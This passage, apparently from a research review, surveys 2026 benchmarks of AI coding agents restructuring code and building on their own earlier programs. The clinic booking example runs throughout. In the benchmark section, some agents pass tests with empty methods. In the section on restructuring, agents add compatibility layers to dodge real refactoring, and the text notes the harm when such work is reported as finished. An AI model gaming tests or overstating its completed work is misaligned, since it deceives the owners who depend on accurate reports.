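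The average of 1,500 days covers only refactorings that somebody approved. In the survey, 71 per cent had at some time wanted to do a large refactoring and been unable to, usually because new features took priority or the expected cost was too high. Only 6 per cent said that the refactoring seemed to offer too little value. The average understates the time needed to repair a typical bad architecture if organisations turned down the most difficult refactorings, and overstates it if they turned down modest ones because nobody would pay to tidy the code.

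In a version history, a file whose structure has not changed in ten years may have a good design, or developers may be afraid to touch it. *Empirical analysis of software refactoring motivation and effects* (2015), a master's thesis at MIT, examined a refactoring that took several years at a large software organisation and found that the code chosen for it differed from the rest in several ways. Comparing refactored code with the rest of a program therefore partly measures how people chose what to refactor.

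Agents will change which repairs developers attempt as well as what those repairs cost. If a repair costs $50 of computing, a developer may try it without asking anyone, and repairs that managers once refused will appear in the records. The average refactoring would then look cheaper even if difficult ones cost as much as before.

### Repositories after agents arrived

Agents leave traces in repositories, such as instruction files and commit messages that list a coding agent as co-author. In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) used these traces to find 74 open-source Java projects that had adopted agents, and matched them with 77 similar projects that showed no such traces when they were selected. They took monthly snapshots of each project over 13 months, centred on the month of adoption, and compared how the two groups changed over that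 period.

A program counted four kinds of architectural smells, which are patterns in the dependency graph that usually indicate a design problem, in every snapshot: cycles, oversized packages, components that use, and are used by, too many others, and packages that depend on less stable ones. Cycles were the most common, averaging 333 per snapshot, while each of the other kinds averaged fewer than ten.

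Adoption increased the amount of code by 12.8 per cent relative to the comparison projects. The number of smells rose by 1.1 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Smells per thousand lines therefore fell by 6.7 per cent, but Larsen and Moghaddam warn against reading this as an improvement, because the projects that adopted agents had grown without losing any smells.

The result is evidence against the fear that agents quickly wreck the structure of the projects they join. If agents added smells as fast as they added code, the number of smells should have risen by about 13 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 8 per cent to a rise of 11 per cent, so a rise nearly that large is still possible. The analysis also lost 16 per cent of the matched projects, including many of the largest, mostly because the counting program failed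 on them.

Six months is a short time for an architectural mistake to matter. The projects were also about six years old on average, so people had settled most of the architecture before agents started working on them. An agent that starts a program from scratch may do worse. SlopCodeBench tests something closer to that case by comparing code that agents have built up themselves with human repositories. Smells also don't cover every kind of mistake. A single new cycle would barely change a count of 333, although in the booking service one cycle nearly doubled the number of files that changes could reach. The clinic's missing time zone would not be counted at all, because a perfectly layered program can still use a badly chosen time format.

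Measurements of the code inside files look worse. A study by He and colleagues examined 806 repositories that had adopted Cursor, an editor with a built-in coding agent. According to Larsen and Moghaddam, it found that code complexity rose by 41 per cent and warnings from automatic code checkers by 30 per cent. Code volume grew by 28.6 per cent, which is enough to explain nearly all of the extra warnings. Complexity relative to code volume still rose by roughly a tenth, so the code does seem to have deteriorated somewhat. A companion study by Agarwal and colleagues found that autonomous agents had larger effects on quality than assistants inside an editor.

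Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more complicated code within modules while respecting the boundaries between them. They have not tested this, and the two studies cover different projects and tools. If they are right, the reactive position is somewhat stronger, because an agent can rewrite and check a tangled function behind a stable interface in isolation, whereas fixing a cycle across forty files may require changes in all of them.

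Developers on some projects also write down the architecture they want. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* examined 184 rules that developers had put in instruction files for agents, such as a rule that one folder must never import code from another. Of these rules, 33 were already broken when developers wrote them, usually by older code, and nearly all of the 33 stayed broken. By contrast, when code moved and a file path in the instructions became wrong, developers or agents corrected the path 61 per cent of the time, mostly in the same commit.

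Of the 7,480 commits compared in the same study, 0.29 per cent of those with a visible trace of an agent broke the rules, against 0.16 per cent of the others. With only 14 violations in total, the difference could easily be chance. The old violations are more informative about repair. In these projects somebody had described the intended structure precisely enough for a program to check, may have noticed that the code departed from it, and had an agent available to fix it. Perhaps the agents tried and failed, or perhaps nobody asked them to try. A commit history rarely records either, so finding out how well agents restructure code requires giving them the task.

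## Experiments in which agents are asked to restructure code

Suppose the clinic's owner discovers the missing time zone and asks an agent to change the design. The agent has to decide how the service should store times, then update every file that relied on the old design. Researchers tested both abilities in 2026, mostly by giving agents code as it was before human developers restructured it.

### Four sets of tasks

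The smallest tasks concern a single method, a function attached to a class of data. *SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) collects 1,099 refactorings of methods from the histories of 18 Java projects. In 922, the developer took one step, such as turning part of a long method into a separate method. In the other 177, the developer combined two steps, such as creating the separate method and moving it to another class. An attempt succeeds if the program compiles, its tests pass, and an automatic detector finds the requested refactoring in the result. The detector is necessary because some attempts passed the tests with empty methods.

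Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026) built the tasks in *SmellBench* by damaging good code. An agent rewrote parts of seven popular Python libraries, each time introducing one of seven structural faults, such as a class that does too many jobs, while keeping the code passing its tests. The 294 resulting cases involve 3.8 files on average. Other agents then had to repair the damage. They were told the type of fault and the files involved, and in one of the two settings they were also told the exact methods and classes. Tests can't measure whether the structure has improved, so a language model compared each repair with the damaged version and graded it from 0 to 1. The original code scored 0.97 for removing the fault.

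*SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on larger changes, using 170 commits in seven programming languages selected from 29,782 candidates. Experts rewrote the task descriptions and removed tests that would have rejected correct solutions or checked unstated requirements. An agent succeeds only if its code passes every remaining test.

The largest changes are in *CODETASTE* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), which draws its 100 tasks from 87 open-source projects. Each task comes with about 80 automatic rules that check whether the old code patterns are gone and the new ones are present. An attempt scores zero if it breaks the project's tests. Otherwise, its score is the share of rules it satisfies.

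| Benchmark | Average size of change | Measure | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Refactor, Xu and colleagues | One method | Share of tasks solved | 75.5% (GPT-5.1-Codex, on a sample of 200) |
| SmellBench, Lin and colleagues | 3.8 files, 233 lines | Grade for removing the fault | 0.50 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| SWE-Bench ProMax, Shi and colleagues | 11.5 files, 262 lines | Share of tasks solved | 41.2% (GPT-5.2) |
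| CodeTaste, Thillen and colleagues | 91.5 files, 2,605 lines | Share of rules satisfied, or zero if tests break | 69.6% (GPT-5.2, with detailed instructions) |

### Carrying out a given design

Results do not get steadily worse as the changes get bigger. GPT-5.2 scored much higher on changes to an average of 91.5 files than on changes to an average of 11.5. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because Thillen and colleagues give partial credit for an unfinished change and Shi and colleagues give none. The smaller tasks also often involve more than restructuring. A language model classified 44 per cent of them as also adding a feature and 41 per cent as also fixing a bug, so an agent can fail one of these tasks without having failed at restructuring. Scores also depend heavily on the program that runs the model. GPT-5.2 solved 21.8 per cent of the same 170 tasks in a minimal agent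 program and 41.2 per cent in OpenHands, which has better tools for editing files and running commands.

Comparisons within one benchmark are more informative than comparisons across benchmarks. In Xu and colleagues' sample, GPT-5.1-Codex completed 138 of 167 one-step refactorings but only 13 of 33 that combined two steps. In most of its failures, it did only one of the steps or made a different change from the one requested. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, completed 33 of the 142 tasks that called for extracting and moving code when it worked alone, and 115 when a second copy of the model reviewed each attempt and sent back criticism. The two models faced different samples, so we can't rank them on this evidence. But the improvement with a reviewer suggests that many of the failures came from not checking the work against the request, which is easier to fix than an inability to write the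 code.

With detailed instructions, GPT-5.2 satisfied 89 per cent of the rules in Thillen and colleagues' tasks and kept the tests passing in 76 of the 100 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 67 per cent and kept the tests passing in only 43. The researchers traced much of this gap to editing style, as Sonnet 4.5 tended to run search-and-replace commands across the whole project, whereas GPT-5.2 edited each place separately. Sonnet 4.5 also ran the tests more often, but in these tasks frequent testing did not make up for less careful editing.

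The attempts were cheap. GPT-5.2 cost an average of $5.17 for each of these large changes, although it reached the $11 limit in 14 of them. On Shi and colleagues' smaller tasks it cost $3.60, and GLM-5, a model that anyone can download, came within five percentage points of it for $0.24. Ten attempts with GLM-5 would therefore cost $2.40, but working out which of them, if any, was right would soon cost more.

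One of Shi and colleagues' tasks resembles the clinic's problem. PlantUML, a program that draws diagrams from text, could produce project schedules only in whole days, because its scheduling code treated a day as the smallest unit of time. Its developers changed the unit to hours, which meant editing 1,629 lines across 94 files. The task is a full redesign because it replaces an early simplification that later code relied on. GPT-5.2 solved 19 per cent of the Java tasks, which include this one.

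Current agents probably do better than the scores in the table. The best score on each of the four benchmarks came from a model released in 2025, and the newest model tested on any of them, MiniMax M2.7, came out in March 2026. Scores for carrying out a given change had been rising quickly. The best of the nine models that Xu and colleagues tested with a simple prompt, DeepSeek-V3, solved 41.6 per cent of the tasks, compared with 75.5 per cent for the newer GPT-5.1-Codex, which could also explore the project and run code. But the tasks come from mature projects that people designed and equipped with tests, and the models may have seen some of the finished versions during training. An agent restructuring an obscure program of its own would have none of these advantages.

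### How a redesign stops halfway

Shi and colleagues examined how two of their six models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, went wrong. The agents edited roughly as many files as the developers had on changes of up to about five files, but fewer on larger changes. Nine tenths of the developers' changes involved no more than about 20 files, compared with about 10 for the agents. The agents often found the central files and edited them correctly, but failed to make the matching changes in distant callers, configuration files, documentation and test fixtures (the prepared data and stand-in parts that tests use). This failure, called incomplete propagation, leaves parts of the old design in place around the new one.

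Suppose the clinic's appointment store has a function, `get_time`, which returns a clock time such as 09:00. The agent replaces it with `get_start`, which returns the local time and the name of the time zone. The old function has twelve callers, counting everything that refers to it by name.

| Caller | Number | What happens if the agent misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Booking rules and web pages | 7 | Tests fail immediately |
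| Monthly reports that no test covers | 2 | The reports fail at the end of the month |
| Script that sends reminders at night | 1 | Patients get no reminders |
| Configuration file for the calendar export | 1 | The export fails the next time it runs |
| Stand-in store that the tests use | 1 | Tests fail even though the new code is correct |

An agent that updates the store and the first seven callers has done most of the editing and got the design right, but the service is still broken in four places. Also, the stand-in store offers only `get_time`, so tests of the corrected booking rules fail, and an agent that trusts those tests may undo its own correct work. Shi and colleagues describe cycles in which agents edited, met a failing test and reverted without reaching the remaining files. Failed attempts took considerably more rounds than successful ones.

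Larger changes fail more often because they give the agent more chances to make a mistake. If an agent has a 95 per cent chance of updating each caller correctly, and the chances are independent, it gets all twelve right 54 per cent of the time. With 90 callers, it gets them all right 1 per cent of the time. Even at 99 per cent per caller, that figure is only about 40 per cent. Real mistakes are not independent, because an agent that forgets one configuration file will probably forget the others. Still, an agent can be very reliable in each file and seldom finish a large redesign without help.

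GPT-5.2 solved 48 per cent of Shi and colleagues' tasks in Python, but only 26 per cent in Go and 19 per cent in Java, even though Go and Java have compilers that should help with refactoring. If a program in either language calls a missing function, it will not build, and the compiler lists the places to fix. Python reports the error only when the faulty line runs. The comparison is weak because each language had fewer than 30 tasks, from different projects. Still, it provides no evidence that compiler errors are enough to get an agent through a large change.

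The diagnosis is based on two models and on counts of edited files, and an agent that edits fewer files than a developer may have found a smaller solution. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in different tasks, which makes the diagnosis more credible. One of the seven faults they studied is "shotgun surgery", where changing a single idea means editing code in many places. Repairing it involved an average of 5.7 files, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 edited 2.7. All the models did badly on this fault but well on deep inlining, which an agent can repair by splitting up code in one place.

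Incomplete propagation does not seem to come from a lack of foresight, since an agent can update twelve callers without a forecast if it has a complete list and enough persistence to finish it. A script could search the project for `get_time` and reject the work until no occurrences remain. That would catch all twelve callers here, but it would miss code that never mentions the function and only receives a clock time from one of the callers. If a routine compares that time with the closing hour at another clinic, somebody has to understand what the value means to see that the routine needs changing.

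An agent can also pass its tests without completing the refactoring. Thillen and colleagues saw agents add a compatibility layer, a piece of code that accepts requests in the old form, to avoid updating hundreds of import statements. At the clinic, the agent could keep `get_time` but have it call `get_start` and discard the time zone. All twelve callers would keep working and every old test would pass, but the callers would still behave as though there were only one local time. Programmers often use such a layer sensibly while they move callers over one by one, but it becomes a problem when the agent reports that the redesign is finished.

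### What happens outside the edited file

The opposite error is to change something without noticing that other files rely on it. In *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple*, Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026) had five model configurations refactor 150 files from 15 Java projects, one file at a time. They chose files that needed work and that other code used, and told the models about those dependencies. The models produced 1,455 complete versions, which the researchers checked against the rest of each project.

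An automatic screen rated 93.8 per cent of the versions as high risk and only eight versions as low risk. The screen flags changes to a file's public interface or dependencies, many of which are harmless, so this figure reflects the screen's strictness more than how often the code fails. The share fell when the researchers required larger changes in dependencies for a high-risk rating. They found at least one broken caller for 7.3 per cent of the versions, and signs of changed behaviour for 19.9 per cent.

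Targeted tests gave a conclusive result for only 65 of the 1,455 versions, so they could not settle how many of the screen's warnings were justified. Of those 65, 60 passed, including 50 that the screen had rated as high risk. Most of the warnings among these 65 therefore appear to have been false alarms, though a refactoring can also change behaviour in ways that tests miss. For the other 95 per cent or so of the versions, an owner would have to rely on the screen or read the code. The expense of this checking is part of the rework cost R and does not fall when models get cheaper.

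In 705 matched pairs, Waseem and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between a team of cooperating agents and a single prompt on the main risk indicators. GPT-4o-mini made a large gain with a reviewer, but that reviewer was helping to complete a named refactoring. It could compare the code with an explicit request, which is easier than noticing that a reasonable-looking change will cause problems in another file.

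### Choosing the design

In the instructed version of Thillen and colleagues' tasks, the agents received a description, about 1,900 characters long, of what to alter and why. A language model had written it from the developers' finished change, so the agents did not have to work out the design themselves. The owner of a badly structured program has no such description. Writing one is part of the redesign, and Ivers and colleagues' survey found that this part is often slow.

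Thillen and colleagues tested this ability by giving the agents only a description of the area that needed attention. The descriptions averaged 38 characters, about the length of "Clean up how appointments store times". The table gives two models' scores, which again combine passing the tests with matching the developers' change.

| What the agent received | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
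| Detailed description of the change | 69.6% | 32.1% |
| Area only | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| Area only, with a written plan first | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Area only, with the best of several plans | 20.6% | 10.1% |

When given only the area, GPT-5.2 still kept the tests passing in 87 of the 100 tasks, but it usually didn't make the changes that the developers had made.

An agent can score low here without choosing badly. One competent programmer, given the request about appointment times, might store the time zone with each appointment, while another might first merge three duplicate date functions, and only one would match the original developer. Nobody has measured how well a second human would score, and Thillen and colleagues say they cannot estimate a realistic upper limit. The fall from 69.6 to 7.9 per cent therefore reflects both poor judgement and ordinary disagreement, in unknown proportions.

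Two further results suggest that poor judgement accounts for some of it. In the last row of the table, the agent wrote several plans, and a judge that had seen the full description picked the closest one. If agents usually thought of the developers' solution but preferred another, this should have raised the score a great deal, but GPT-5.2 reached only 20.6 per cent. The researchers also read a sample of the changes, and some contained mistakes that no reasonable difference of opinion about design would explain. Some agents had fixed on a conspicuous detail, such as a typing error in a class name, and ignored the wider problem. Others had worked on a different part of the system.

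Earlier studies reached similar conclusions. Liu and colleagues, as summarised by Thillen and colleagues, found that models identified fewer than a fifth of the refactoring opportunities that people had proposed. Waseem and colleagues report that the models in Liu and colleagues' study did substantially better when the prompt named the category of refactoring to look for. Horikawa and colleagues studied refactoring by coding agents in practice. According to Shi and colleagues, they found that agents made low-level edits and left high-level design problems alone.

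Writing a plan before editing nearly doubled GPT-5.2's score. The same model wrote the plan from the same short description, so any gain came from thinking about the whole change before starting, not from new information. With a plan, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 also made changes two to three times as large. This is weak evidence that planning ahead helps an agent repair code, even if it didn't plan ahead when it wrote the original. MiniMax M2.7's score fell from 7.0 per cent to 3.4 per cent with a plan, the average gain across five agents was about two percentage points, and with only 100 tasks, even GPT-5.2's improvement could be partly luck.

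A good designer also has to recognise when a repair is unnecessary. Dinu, Mihăescu and Rebedea built a separate benchmark, also called SmellBench, in which agents repair architectural smells reported by an analysis tool. They score agents on how well they repair smells, whether they spot false alarms, and how they affect the codebase overall. According to Waseem and colleagues, some of the reported smells were not real problems, and agents that repaired aggressively could introduce new smells. Telling an agent to remove every reported smell might therefore make a program worse.

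### Turning a design into something an agent can check

Even a well-chosen design makes an agent's job harder at first, because the code has to fit a structure as well as work. Dente, Satriani and Papotti measured this effect in *Constraint Decay* (2026), using agents that wrote the server side of web applications. The agents passed fewer tests when they had to meet structural requirements, such as fixed layers or a prescribed way of reaching the database. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* gives the average drop as 27 percentage points, while *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) gives it as 30, over 80 tasks and seven models. The study did not test refactoring directly, because its agents were building new code, but an agent doing a redesign also has to write code that both works and fits a structure.

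A reactive agent has little reason to accept that loss unless something reports that it has ignored the required structure, but developers can set up checks that do this. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* also describes CodeSpec, a system in which a language model turns a design into small programs that check whether the required parts exist, whether they are connected as intended, and how data flows between them. On complex tasks, agents that received these checks while they worked reached a pass rate of 71.8 per cent, compared with 43.8 per cent for agents given the design only as text. Such checks give an agent an error message as soon as it departs from the structure, and it can respond as it would to any failing test.

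For the clinic, one such check might forbid any function from returning an appointment time without a time zone. It would reject the compatibility layer and catch the routine that passes clock times along without referencing `get_time`. An agent could then work through the failures one at a time with very little foresight. But whoever writes the check has to know that a time without a zone is a mistake. A check requiring plain UTC would have led the agent just as efficiently to the wrong design.

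## Experiments in which agents build on their own earlier code

In the experiments above, the agent had instructions to restructure the code, and people had designed nearly all of the programs. The clinic's agent, by contrast, wrote the booking service itself and receives only requests for new features, so a redesign will happen only if the agent decides to do one. Several groups have studied this situation by giving agents a series of tasks on one program and keeping the agents' code from one task to the next.

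### Programs that grow one specification at a time

SlopCodeBench, the source of the code-search example, has 36 problems, each split into three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. The agent starts with an empty folder and writes a program for the first specification. It receives each later specification in a new session, with its earlier code but no memory of having written it. Orlanski and colleagues specify only the program's external behaviour, so the agent chooses the internal structure and then has to work with it. They also hide the tests, because the agent could infer from them how the program is supposed to be organised.

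The code-search tool has one more stage than the four described earlier. The agent has to add finer selection rules and automatic fixes after it adds the search by grammatical structure and before it adds the last three languages. In one solution, a function had grown to 117 lines by the final checkpoint, with branches for every kind of rule inside one loop.

Orlanski and colleagues score each checkpoint on three measures. The strict measure requires the program to pass every test for the current specification and all earlier ones. The isolated measure counts only the current specification's tests, and the core measure counts only tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows. GPT-5.5 had the highest strict score of 15 models, passing 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8 per cent). Its isolated score was 28.1 per cent and its core score was 66.8 per cent, just below Claude Opus 4.6's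 67.3 per cent. No model passed every checkpoint of any problem.

These scores alone are weak evidence about architecture. GPT-5.5 failed most checkpoints even when the earlier tests didn't count, perhaps often because it guessed wrong about an edge case that the specification left open. On the strict measure, an agent that makes one such mistake at the second checkpoint also fails every later checkpoint until it repairs the mistake, and if it can't see the tests, it may never learn about it.

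Between the first and last checkpoints of a problem, the core pass rate fell from 64.6 per cent to 35.5 per cent, while the average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2 times. The agents also changed less of their programs over time, with changed lines falling from 97.4 per cent of the program early in the sequence to 29.5 per cent late in it.

An agent that rewrote its program for each specification would have kept that percentage high, so the agents were mostly patching. But the figure doesn't show that they patched when they should have redesigned. The percentage falls as a program grows even if the agent adds the same amount of code each time, since 300 new lines change a 300-line program by 100 per cent and a 1,000-line program by only 30. The later specifications may also be harder than the early ones. Nobody ran the later checkpoints from a well-designed starting point, so we can't tell how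 much of the decline came from the agents' choices.

### What structural erosion measures

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. Their main measure, structural erosion, starts from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and is roughly one more than the number of places where it branches. They give each function a mass, and then calculate how much of the program's mass is in functions with a complexity above 10:

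mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose the first version of the search tool has four functions, each with 25 lines, a complexity of 6, and therefore a mass of 6 × 5 = 30. The agent then supports more languages and rule types by adding branches to the matching function, and leaves the other three unchanged.

| Version (invented) | Matching function | Its mass | Total mass | Erosion |
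|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Complexity 6, 25 lines | 30 | 120 | 0 |
| Second | Complexity 12, 49 lines | 84 | 174 | 0.48 |
| Third | Complexity 20, 100 lines | 200 | 290 | 0.69 |

If the agent had instead written a new function of the original size for each addition, erosion would have stayed at zero. Erosion jumps in the second version partly because the measure excludes functions with a complexity of 10 or less and counts those above 10 in full.

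Erosion rose in 77 per cent of the agents' runs. The average number of highly branching functions per program rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that read command-line options with a standard library. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had grown to 240 lines and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which handled each of seven options with the same pair of branches, and never moved the repeated code into a helper function. Models differ in how their code gets worse. In a blog post on early results, Orlanski describes Opus 4.6 as copying code and sprawling, and GPT-5.3 Codex as adding too much abstraction.

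For comparison, the researchers measured 473 Python repositories. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in the repositories. It rose in 53 per cent of the repositories that had enough history to measure. Erosion also grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but this difference is hard to interpret because a step was a whole new specification for an agent and the gap between two sampled commits for a repository. The repositories had also survived long enough for someone to include them, while the agents' programs were all new.

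A more serious problem is that erosion barely predicts trouble. An appendix gives its correlation with the next checkpoint's pass rate as −0.018, practically zero, and with the next checkpoint's cost as 0.167. Program length predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. So the agents' code does become less tidy, but this has not been shown to make their later work fail. The measure also wouldn't detect the clinic's missing time zone, because that mistake adds no branches.

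Newer models have scored only slightly better. Snorkel AI, which helped to fund the benchmark, publishes a leaderboard on its *Software Engineering* page. It lists strict scores of 16.33 per cent for GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting and 14.29 per cent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Snorkel AI had earlier listed GPT-5.5 at 14.29 per cent too, so Astra leads by four checkpoints. Astra's code is less repetitive than GPT-5.5's, but its erosion is slightly higher, at 0.559 against 0.494. Opus 5.5 reached 74 per cent on the core measure, so the newest models are getting better at what the specifications state but still fail on the rest.

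### Planning before each stage

If foresight matters, agents that plan should do better. In their plain prompt, Orlanski and colleagues told the agent only to solve the specification. They also tried two alternatives. One listed bad habits to avoid, such as oversized functions and needless checks. In the other, they told the agent to plan first, write a simple solution, check the edge cases and then refactor.

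| Model | Strict score: plain | Strict score: bad habits listed | Strict score: plan first | Erosion: plain | Erosion: bad habits listed | Erosion: plan first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 11.2% | 8.2% | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 9.2% | 9.7% | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.2% | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Planning first gave all three models tidier code but lower strict scores. GPT-5.5 fell from 29 fully correct checkpoints to 16. GPT-5.4 lost only two, which could easily be chance, and core scores rose very slightly for all three models. Still, these results are evidence against the simple argument that foresight helps because a more careful agent writes better-structured code, which then gives correct results.

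It is weaker evidence about lookahead itself. The planning prompt covered what the agent had to implement now and didn't mention what a later specification might require, so an agent could follow it and still plan a Python-only search tool. The prompt also included a refactoring step and a list of style rules, and any of the three may have lowered the scores. Thillen and colleagues found that planning helped GPT-5.2 with restructuring, but their plan was about the structure of the code, while this one was mostly about the next feature.

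### Longer sequences in real projects

SlopCodeBench uses exercises written by researchers, whereas *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), originally named *EvoClaw*, uses the histories of seven open-source projects in five programming languages. It groups the developers' commits into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of functionality that changed 27 files on average. An agent works through a project's milestones in order, always building on its own code. For comparison, it also attempts each milestone separately, starting from the developers' code.

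The best models scored above 80 per cent when they worked on milestones separately, but the highest score in sequence was 38 per cent, from Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2 per cent to 21.1. No model completed more than 13.4 per cent of the milestones in sequence with every test passing.

These scores combine two measures. Recall is the share of newly required tests that the agent gets to pass. Precision compares the tests it fixes with the tests it breaks:

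precision = (fixed + 1) ÷ (fixed + broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is low if either is low. An average milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,200 old ones. Suppose an agent passes all 17 new tests but breaks 50 old ones. Its recall is 1, its precision is 18 ÷ 68, or 0.26, and its score is 0.42, even though it did everything requested and broke less than 1 per cent of what worked before. The fall from 80 to 38 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the agents lost half of their ability to write features.

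Deng and colleagues found that the stronger models added functionality at an almost constant rate over the sequence, while precision levelled off as unrepaired breakages accumulated. They traced the failures of Opus 4.6 to their origins and attributed about 57 per cent of the events to logic errors, where the agent changed the right thing but wrote a bug. For much of the sequence, agents needed less effort than on the separate tasks, apparently because they already knew the code, but they needed considerably more towards the end.

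This looks more like carelessness than bad architecture, but the language model that assigned the causes could choose only between faulty logic, a missing component and an unnecessary change, so it could not have identified poor design as a cause. When a later milestone fails in this experiment, we also don't know whether the inherited code was badly structured or merely broken.

### The same task from two histories

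*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate those two explanations. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three changes, taken from 50 Python repositories. The agent makes each later change twice, once starting from the developers' versions of the earlier changes and once from its own. The request, the agent and the hidden tests stay the same, so any consistent difference comes from the inherited code.

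The experiment covered five coding systems, each with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and produced 1,996 pairs of runs. Agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own earlier code (95 per cent interval 4.1 to 7.2), and their completion rate was lower in all ten combinations of system and model. On the first change in each sequence, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the loss.

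The researchers then checked whether the agent's inherited code still passed the tests for the earlier changes. In the table, an agent succeeds only if it completes the new task and all the earlier tests pass at the end.

| Later tasks | Pairs | Success from developers' history | Success from own history | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) |
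| Inherited code fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
| Inherited code passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
| The same, without tasks already solved or impossible to check | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) |

Part of the large loss in the second row is automatic, because a test that was already failing counts against the agent unless the agent repairs it. But even when only the new task is counted, the agents succeeded 7.6 points less often in these cases. The disadvantage disappeared where the inherited code passed its tests. The last row excludes ten tasks that an earlier change had happened to solve, so the agents were not just benefiting from work already done.

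This is the best evidence for the reactive position among these studies. It suggests that an agent can build on its own code about as well as on a human developer's, provided that it hasn't left anything broken. On the 325 tasks that agents completed from both histories, they also used only about 3 per cent more tokens when building on their own code. Pan and colleagues found no link between failure on the next task and any of six properties of the earlier changes, including their size and complexity. However, they had only 36 failures to analyse, so they could have missed a real effect.

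That condition is hard to meet. About two thirds of the later tasks started from code that was already failing earlier tests, and agents almost never repaired it. In one project, an agent had to make a program accept a patch as a string of text. The agent split the text in a way that lost the line endings, and the code failed a hidden test. When the agent later had to add a similar feature, it found its own faulty code and copied it. If it had been able to run the earlier tests, it could have noticed the mistake at once. The owner of a real codebase can usually let agents run those tests, so this part of the loss may be largely avoidable.

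The result is much weaker evidence about architecture. The median repository has 1,744 lines of Python, and the median change by the developers touched one file and 17 lines. By the third task, an agent has made two small changes to a program that people designed. It has had little opportunity to choose a data model or divide the program into parts, and a bad choice could have caused trouble in only one or two later tasks. The propagation problem described earlier also needs a larger program, since even a change that can reach every file in a 14-module repository affects little code.

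An average can also hide rare but serious mistakes. In the last row of the table, the agent succeeded on 36 tasks only when it started from the developers' history, and on 53 only when it started from its own. Each run happened once, so many of these differences were probably due to luck, but one of the published cases was not. An agent had to make a scheduling program work in Python 3, where a function called `xrange` no longer exists. The developers had defined the old name once for the whole file. The agent rewrote only the places that the task exercised, and its version passed the tests for that change and the next. By the third task, the file contained newer code from the project's history that relied on the old name, and eight of the ten tests failed.

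The agent was somewhat unlucky, because the newer code came from developers who knew about their own definition. An agent maintaining the program alone would have written that code differently, but programs with several contributors are common. As in the clinic's case, a narrow solution passed every test until something new depended on the part it had left out.

The interval in the last row excludes a disadvantage of more than half a point in completing the task with all tests passing. For completing the new task alone, the estimate was −1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6, so a modest disadvantage remains possible.

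### Designs that later agents have to use

A library, a package of code that other programs call, gives its designer more room for architectural mistakes. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents write libraries for 15 purposes, such as reading command-line options. Each agent received a list of required capabilities and two or three sample uses, and it chose the interface. Three less capable agents then used the libraries to write programs for a total of 242 problems. The score rewards programs that pass their tests and are about as simple as an expert's solution.

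Claude Opus 5.5 designed the best libraries, which scored 48.9. Established libraries written by people scored 2.3 points less, and working without a library scored about 12 points less than that. Some agents' libraries lowered scores. Programs built on DeepSeek V4 Pro's libraries scored about 9 per cent lower than programs built without a library.

In 11 of the 15 cases, the agents reproduced the main ideas of the established human library without internet access. They had in effect learned from other people's attempts, which supports the earlier suggestion that an agent writing an ordinary kind of software is more like a designer on a fourth attempt than on a first. The result doesn't show how well agents would design a kind of program that has no established design to copy.

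The remaining mistakes were mostly in the interface. The researchers examined a sample of programs with too much code and attributed 64 per cent of the cases to a library that was rigid or hard to use, and 14 per cent to a missing capability. Programs passed between 84 and 87 per cent of their tests whichever library they used, and about as many without one. But programs that used a rigid or awkward library needed more code, all of which their maintainers would have to read and change.

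GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 2.3 points when the researchers told it to sketch some programs that would use its library before designing it, and to have other agents try the result. The model didn't have to predict what users would want, because it could simulate some users and watch them struggle. This is one way in which planning takes less effort when code is easy to produce, as discussed earlier, though the gain was small.

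Two other tests varied the tidiness of the code and kept the later task the same. *A cleaner codebase results in less token usage*, by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code quality, reports on 27 tasks that agents carried out on cleaner and messier code. The share of tasks they completed differed by only 0.9 percentage points, but on the cleaner code they returned about a third less often to files they had already edited. Some tasks took 40 per cent fewer input tokens on the cleaner code, while a few took slightly more.

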